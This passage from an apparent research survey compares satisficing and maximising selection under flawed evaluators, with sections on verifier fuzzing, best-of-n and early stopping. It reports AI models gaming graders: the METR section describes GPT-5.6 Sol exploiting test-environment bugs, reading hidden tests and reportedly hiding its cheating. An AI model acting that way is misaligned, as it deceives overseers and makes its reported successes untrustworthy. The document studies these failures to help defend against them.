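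Ray deliberately added common programming mistakes to verifiers, which then accepted 83% of wrong arithmetic answers, 87% of wrong tool requests and 56% of wrong programs. The stricter versions accepted none of these. For arithmetic, requiring the model to mark its final answer cut the rate to 23%, and comparing numbers more precisely cut it to zero.

He also ran a search that chose among prepared answers and learned only from the rewards. With the faulty arithmetic verifier, it found an exploit within two attempts in 94 of 100 trials, and within four attempts in all of them. A simple learning program reached an average reward of 0.97 with that verifier, although only 17% of its answers were correct. With the strict verifier, its average reward was 0.91 and 91% of its answers were correct. Ray did not train a language model. He had also put the exploits among the prepared answers, so they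 may be harder to find in practice.

The method can also test existing software. Math-verify, an open-source program for checking mathematical answers, accepted 10 of the 60 wrong answers in Ray's set. All ten mentioned the correct number but didn't properly mark it as the final answer, so they count as wrong only under his stricter rules. Another checker accepted none of the 60, but it could read only 76 out of 100 answers, while Math-verify could read 90. A verifier can have a low rate of false acceptances because it can read fewer kinds of answer.

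Fuzzing covers the mistakes its designer thinks to generate. Sampling from the untrained model finds errors without anyone having to think of them first, provided they are common enough. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. On tasks with at least one such program, 46% of the programs rewarded during training were false acceptances by the same standard, compared with 2% on the other tasks. Repairing the tests for the worst 18 of the 250 tasks would have removed about half of all false acceptances.

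This check works well when the exploits come from the model's existing mistakes. It cannot reveal an exploit that appears only later in training, and it needs a second set of tests good enough to expose the false acceptances. Developers could repeat it as the model changes, for the same reason they have to label new runs when using the stopping rule by Hegazy and colleagues.

### Cheating by a released model

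Large models also exploit errors after training, when they work as agents that can run programs and change files. Thaman, cited in Gupta and Joshi's survey, found that 13 leading models exploited the graders of such tasks at rates from 0% to 22.3%. Protecting the graders better reduced the rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering the models' success on the tasks.

METR (2026), an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, encountered this problem in June 2026 when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It tried to estimate the model's *time horizon*, which is the time a skilled person would need for software tasks that the model completes half of the time. METR counts it as cheating when a model raises its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. It detected a higher rate of cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested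 with the same basic setup.

The estimate depends almost entirely on how one counts these attempts.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| METR discards the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | more than 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Counting them as failures may understate what the model can do, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it without cheating.

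In some of the cases METR describes, Sol obtained information about hidden tests or found hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. A hidden test protects a satisficer only while the generator cannot access it. The programmer with the date function could keep her tests on another computer, but an agent working in the environment where its tests run may have many ways to access them.

The rate of cheating also depends on the model's instructions, as METR points out, so it could differ in ordinary use. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model also tried to hide its cheating. Any cheating that METR missed would count as an honest success even in the lowest of the three estimates.

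## Does a satisficer do less harm than a maximiser with the same flawed evaluator?

Most of the experiments on test suites and graders cannot be used to compare a satisficer with a maximiser, because their verifiers only accept or reject. Every option that passes then has the highest possible score, so a maximiser that breaks ties at random chooses among the passing options just as a satisficer does. The two rules differ only when the evaluator gives graded scores, such as marks from 0 to 10.

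Suppose that in the earlier illustration with two ways to pass, every exploit gets the highest possible score. A satisficer takes the first option that passes, while a maximiser draws 1,000 options blindly and takes the best. If one proposal in 1,000 is an exploit, the maximiser draws at least one with a probability of

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%,

and whenever it draws one, it takes it.

| Chance of taking an exploit | One proposal in 1,000 is an exploit | One proposal in ten is an exploit |
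|---|---|---|
| Satisficer, low threshold | 1% | 50% |
| Satisficer, high threshold | 50% | 99% |
| Maximiser, 1,000 draws | 63% | almost 100% |

A satisficer is much safer than a maximiser when few options exploit the evaluator's errors and many acceptable options pass the threshold. When the threshold is high, the satisficer is only slightly safer.

Much of this advantage comes from looking at fewer options. With the low threshold and rare exploits, the satisficer examines about ten options on average. A maximiser that drew only ten would also take an exploit 1% of the time. In general, the satisficer examines N = 1/(h + x) options on average, where h is the rate of honest passes and x the rate of exploits. Its chance of taking an exploit is x/(h + x), or Nx. If exploits get the top score, a maximiser that draws N options takes one with probability 1 − (1 − x)ᴺ, which is never more than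 Nx, so it is at least as likely as the satisficer to avoid them.

The satisficer finds acceptable options more often because it keeps drawing until an option passes the evaluator. With the high threshold and rare exploits, it examines 500 options on average and ends with an acceptable option 50% of the time and an exploit 50% of the time. A maximiser that draws 500 options ends with an acceptable option 24% of the time, an exploit 39% of the time, and a non-exploit that falls short of the threshold 37% of the time. The satisficer therefore does better if an exploit is no worse than a mediocre option, but the maximiser with 500 draws is safer if an exploit could black out a city.

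### Where on the scale the errors lie

A threshold helps most when the error grows steadily with the estimate. The coding agent that loosened an energy grid's safety limits might be such a case, if each loosening prevents a few more shutdowns but adds more and more to the risk of a blackout. Suppose the error is a tenth of the square of the estimate U, so that the true value is V = U − U²/10. An agent that loosens the limits gradually and stops at an estimate of 5 gets the highest possible true value, 2.5. Even a badly chosen threshold of 8 leaves a true value of 1.6. A maximiser continues for as long as it can raise the estimate, and the true value falls to zero at an estimate of 10 and to −2.4 at 12.

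With some exploits, an agent can jump straight to the top score without passing through the milder cases. The threshold then helps only while these exploits are rare compared with options that pass legitimately, as in the table above.

Exploits can also score just above the threshold. A restaurant owner who wants to appear in searches for "four stars or more" has a reason to buy reviews only until his average reaches 4.0. Suppose that one proposal in ten is such an exploit and one in ten passes honestly with a higher score. The satisficer draws five options on average and takes an exploit half of the time. A maximiser that draws five options takes an exploit only if it draws at least one and no honest pass, which happens 26% of the time. With 1,000 draws it almost never takes one. Stopping early therefore does more harm here than continuing, and lowering the threshold removes none of these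 exploits. Raising it slightly would exclude them only until the owner bought a few more reviews.

### Thresholds and best-of-n at equal cost

In *ROC-n-reroll*, Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) compare the two rules for answers that are either right or wrong. Their satisficer draws answers until one scores above a threshold, and their maximiser uses best-of-n. They describe the evaluator by its ROC curve, which plots the share of right answers that pass against the share of wrong answers that pass at every threshold. The curve is concave if a higher score never makes an answer less likely to be right.

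With a concave curve, stricter selection never makes either rule less accurate. If both rules use the same number of answers on average, the satisficer is at least as accurate as the maximiser. For example, if the evaluator is perfect and one answer in five is right, a satisficer needs five answers on average and always ends with a right one, while best-of-5 succeeds only 67% of the time. As selection becomes stricter, the two rules approach the same accuracy, which depends on the ratio of right to wrong answers at the very top of the scale.

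When the curve is concave and the answers come from a fixed distribution, a threshold has no Goodhart failure to prevent, and the satisficer's advantage is that it needs less computation. Accuracy can fall as selection tightens only if some high-scoring answers are worse than lower-scoring ones. In that case, the satisficer is no longer guaranteed to do at least as well.

In Wahi's example with five outputs, evaluator A correctly scores output c highly but scores two rare, worse outputs even higher. The values below are the true values for a blind satisficer and for best-of-n with the same average number of draws.

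| Threshold | Average draws | Satisficer | Best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 5 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| 0.92 | 25 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| 1.00 | 200 | 0.10 | 0.21 |

With a threshold of 0.80, the satisficer does better than best-of-n with any number of draws, since best-of-n peaks at 0.68, with eight draws. With a threshold of 0.92, it does worse than best-of-25, because that threshold excludes output c, while best-of-25 still picks c about 36% of the time, when no overrated output turns up. A satisficer can therefore do better than a maximiser if its threshold is well placed, but worse if the threshold is too high. With evaluator B, which overrates the most common output, best-of-n gets worse as soon as it takes more than one draw, and no threshold raises the satisficer's average noticeably above that of a random draw.

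Dorner and colleagues also tested the rules on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH500. A small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, wrote the answers. A larger model marked each answer from 0 to 10 five times, and the average was its score. The satisficer was limited to 25 attempts. With equal computation, it was more accurate than best-of-n, but the gap disappeared as best-of-n drew more answers. The threshold therefore saved computation without clearly changing the accuracy that the two rules eventually reached.

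Iyengar compares satisficers and maximisers by precision, the share of chosen answers that are correct. A satisficer gets the average precision above its threshold, while a maximiser gets the precision at the top of the scale, and the only way to know which is higher is to measure them. He compared using language model judges to accept answers with taking the answer scored highest by Weaver, a system that combines many weak verifiers.

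On the MATH-500 mathematics problems, taking the highest-scoring answer was correct 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% with the judges. On the GPQA science questions, it was correct only about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% for accepting answers after a single call to a judge. The evaluators differed as well as the selection rules, so these results do not isolate the effect of maximising. They show that high scores from the same system can predict correct answers well on one set of questions and poorly on another.

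### When optimisation increases by degrees

Maximisers often improve one policy step by step instead of choosing from a list, so a designer can stop them at any point. Whether stopping early helps depends on how inaccurate the estimate is.

The SatisfIA project, which designs agents that aim at a target, simulated an agent that divides a household's budget among several goods. The household's true value is the sum of c × log f over the goods, where c is how much the household values a good and f is the share of the budget spent on it. The best plan spends in proportion to c, but the agent has only estimates of c. If it maximises, it loses an amount proportional to the KL divergence between the true and estimated proportions. If the household values two goods equally, the divergence is 0.51 when the agent believes the proportions are 90 to 10, and 1.61 when it believes they are 99 to 1. The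 loss grows without limit as the estimate for one good approaches zero.

The simulation ranked 1,000 random budgets from lowest to highest by the agent's estimate and averaged their true values over many households. When the estimates of c were typically wrong by a factor of about 2.7, true value rose up to the top-ranked budget, so choosing a lower-ranked one would have lost value. When they were typically wrong by a factor of about 20, true value rose until roughly the 950th budget and fell sharply over the last 50. Always choosing the budget at the 95th percentile would then have been better than maximising. But a satisficer with its threshold there would accept any of the last 50 budgets, including the top one. It would also need an upper limit to avoid them, as in SatisfIA's designs.

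In a second simulation, an agent learned what a person valued from a slightly unreliable ranking of 20 possible states of the world. It then chose the state it rated best out of 1,000 new ones. Over 100 runs, its choice was among the truly best 10% about a quarter of the time, clearly more often than a random choice would be. Its choice was also among the worst 20% about a quarter of the time, compared with a fifth for a random choice. Maximising may therefore have made very bad outcomes more likely, but 100 runs are too few to be sure of such a small difference.

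Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the same rise and fall in agents that maximise a proxy reward in small artificial worlds, such as a grid with a cliff along one edge. They made the proxies by mixing the true reward with a random one. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. In the rest, it ended no lower than any earlier peak, so there was no such decline for early stopping to prevent.

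They explain the fall geometrically. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later actions counting less. The possible policies form a solid with flat faces. Each reward corresponds to a direction in this space, and a policy earns more the further it lies in that direction. An agent that maximises the proxy first moves its policy straight in the proxy's direction. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90°, this also increases the true reward. When the policy reaches a face of the solid, it has to move along that face instead, which may lower the true reward.

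This gives a rule for stopping. Suppose the designer knows that the angle between the two rewards is at most θ, and the agent is moving at an angle φ to the proxy's direction. The true reward then points at most φ + θ away from the agent's path, so it cannot fall while φ + θ is below 90°, which is the same as

cos φ > sin θ.

Here cos φ is the proxy reward gained per unit of movement, as a fraction of the fastest possible gain. With θ = 30°, the agent should stop once it gains reward at less than half the fastest rate. This agent stops when improvement has become too slow, whereas a satisficer stops when the score is high enough.

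The early-stopping rule prevented every fall in true reward in the experiments. It also lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world, because it stops as soon as any true reward within the angle θ could fall. Karwowski and colleagues acknowledge that it can earn less true reward than plain maximisation. If the actual angle is larger than θ, the agent can in the worst case do as badly as one that never stops early.

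*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reports the standard early measurements for language models. The experiments used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained a proxy on its verdicts. As optimisation against the proxy moved a language model further from its starting point, measured by KL divergence, the model's gold score first rose and then fell. Reinforcement learning needed a larger KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to overoptimise. But the relationship between proxy score and gold score was similar for the two methods, so a threshold on the proxy score could carry over between them better than a limit on KL divergence.

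In these experiments, adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score the model reached at a given divergence, but did not measurably improve the gold score.

### Finding the point at which to stop

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* calls the amount of selection beyond which the true reward declines the "hacking threshold". The paper states a theorem that, as n grows in best-of-n, the true reward changes direction at most once, for any true reward that is bounded and never negative. It may therefore rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. If the theorem is right, the best n would be easy to find.

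The theorem is too strong as stated. Suppose that only two groups of options are acceptable, those in the lower half of the proxy's ranking and those between the 90th and 99th percentiles. The chance that best-of-n takes an acceptable option is

0.5ⁿ + 0.99ⁿ − 0.9ⁿ.

This is 59% for a single draw, 37% for four, 71% for 25 and 37% for 100. Someone who stopped at the early decline would miss the best setting. The claim does hold if the average true reward itself changes direction at most once from the bottom of the ranking to the top.

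The paper offers an algorithm called HedgeTune for finding the hacking threshold. It adjusts the number of draws, or the strictness of the choice among them, and needs both the proxy and true scores for a sample of outputs. Proxy scores alone can't reliably show when hacking begins because, as Wahi points out, the true reward may begin to fall while the proxy score is still rising.

A designer also cannot safely extrapolate from weaker selection. Dorner and colleagues prove that almost any accuracy measurements taken up to some level of selection are consistent with both an evaluator that leads to 0% accuracy under the strictest selection and one that leads to 100%. If the ROC curve is known to be concave, accuracy cannot fall as selection gets stricter, but it could still end up anywhere from its current level to 100%. On one GSM8K question, best-of-n gave almost the same results with different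 evaluators when choosing among up to three answers, but very different results with more.

This supports the claim in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, as long as "in advance" means before testing selection at the intended strength. For a blind satisficer, such a test can take relatively few draws. The designer draws options until 59 have passed the threshold, then checks the true value of those 59. If all of them are good, the designer can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of accepted options are bad. At a pass rate of 10%, this takes about 590 draws. The same test on a maximiser that considers 1,000 options per choice also requires checking 59 true values, but it takes 59,000 draws, about 100 times as many.

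The sample also has to represent the tasks the satisficer will work on. Iyengar set thresholds for software patches using labelled attempts at other issues. One version of his method assumed that the evaluator was equally accurate on every issue. When 16 attempts were available, this version set the threshold too strictly and solved on average 2.36 percentage points fewer issues than the best thresholds in hindsight. A version that let the evaluator's accuracy vary from issue to issue reduced the gap to 0.33 points. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, the gap was 2.62 points.

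The amount of information about true value also limits how much selection is worthwhile. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study a proxy that learns from M comparisons, each recording which of two answers a judge prefers. In their mathematical model, the true values of answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. If K is the KL divergence from the original policy, the average gain in true value is at most

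σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Selection beyond a KL divergence of K = log(1 + 2pM) cannot raise this limit, because the comparisons contain too little information. A blind satisficer's KL divergence is log(1/P(pass)), so it reaches K at a pass rate of 1/(1 + 2pM). With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1%, that means accepting about one option in 6,000. Doubling the useful divergence would mean accepting one option in 36 million and take about 1.8 billion comparisons.

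Aouad and colleagues tested the form of this law with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They collected 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and ran as many as 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results and fitted better than the alternatives they tried.

A designer can use the law to set a rough limit on selection without further checks of true value, although someone still has to estimate p. But each comparison is itself a partial observation of true value, and in these experiments the judge's scores defined true value. If human judges share a bias, such as a preference for confident answers, more comparisons will reproduce it, and the formula will allow stricter selection on a faulty estimate.

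As with the earlier tests, the designer has to repeat the check on accepted options whenever the generator changes. In the example at the start, a satisficer with the low threshold and rare exploits has a 56% chance of passing the test with 59 options. If a directed search then makes exploits a hundred times as common, a much smaller sample can reveal the change, provided the checker can recognise an exploit. The chance that ten accepted options would include no exploits is about one in 1,000.
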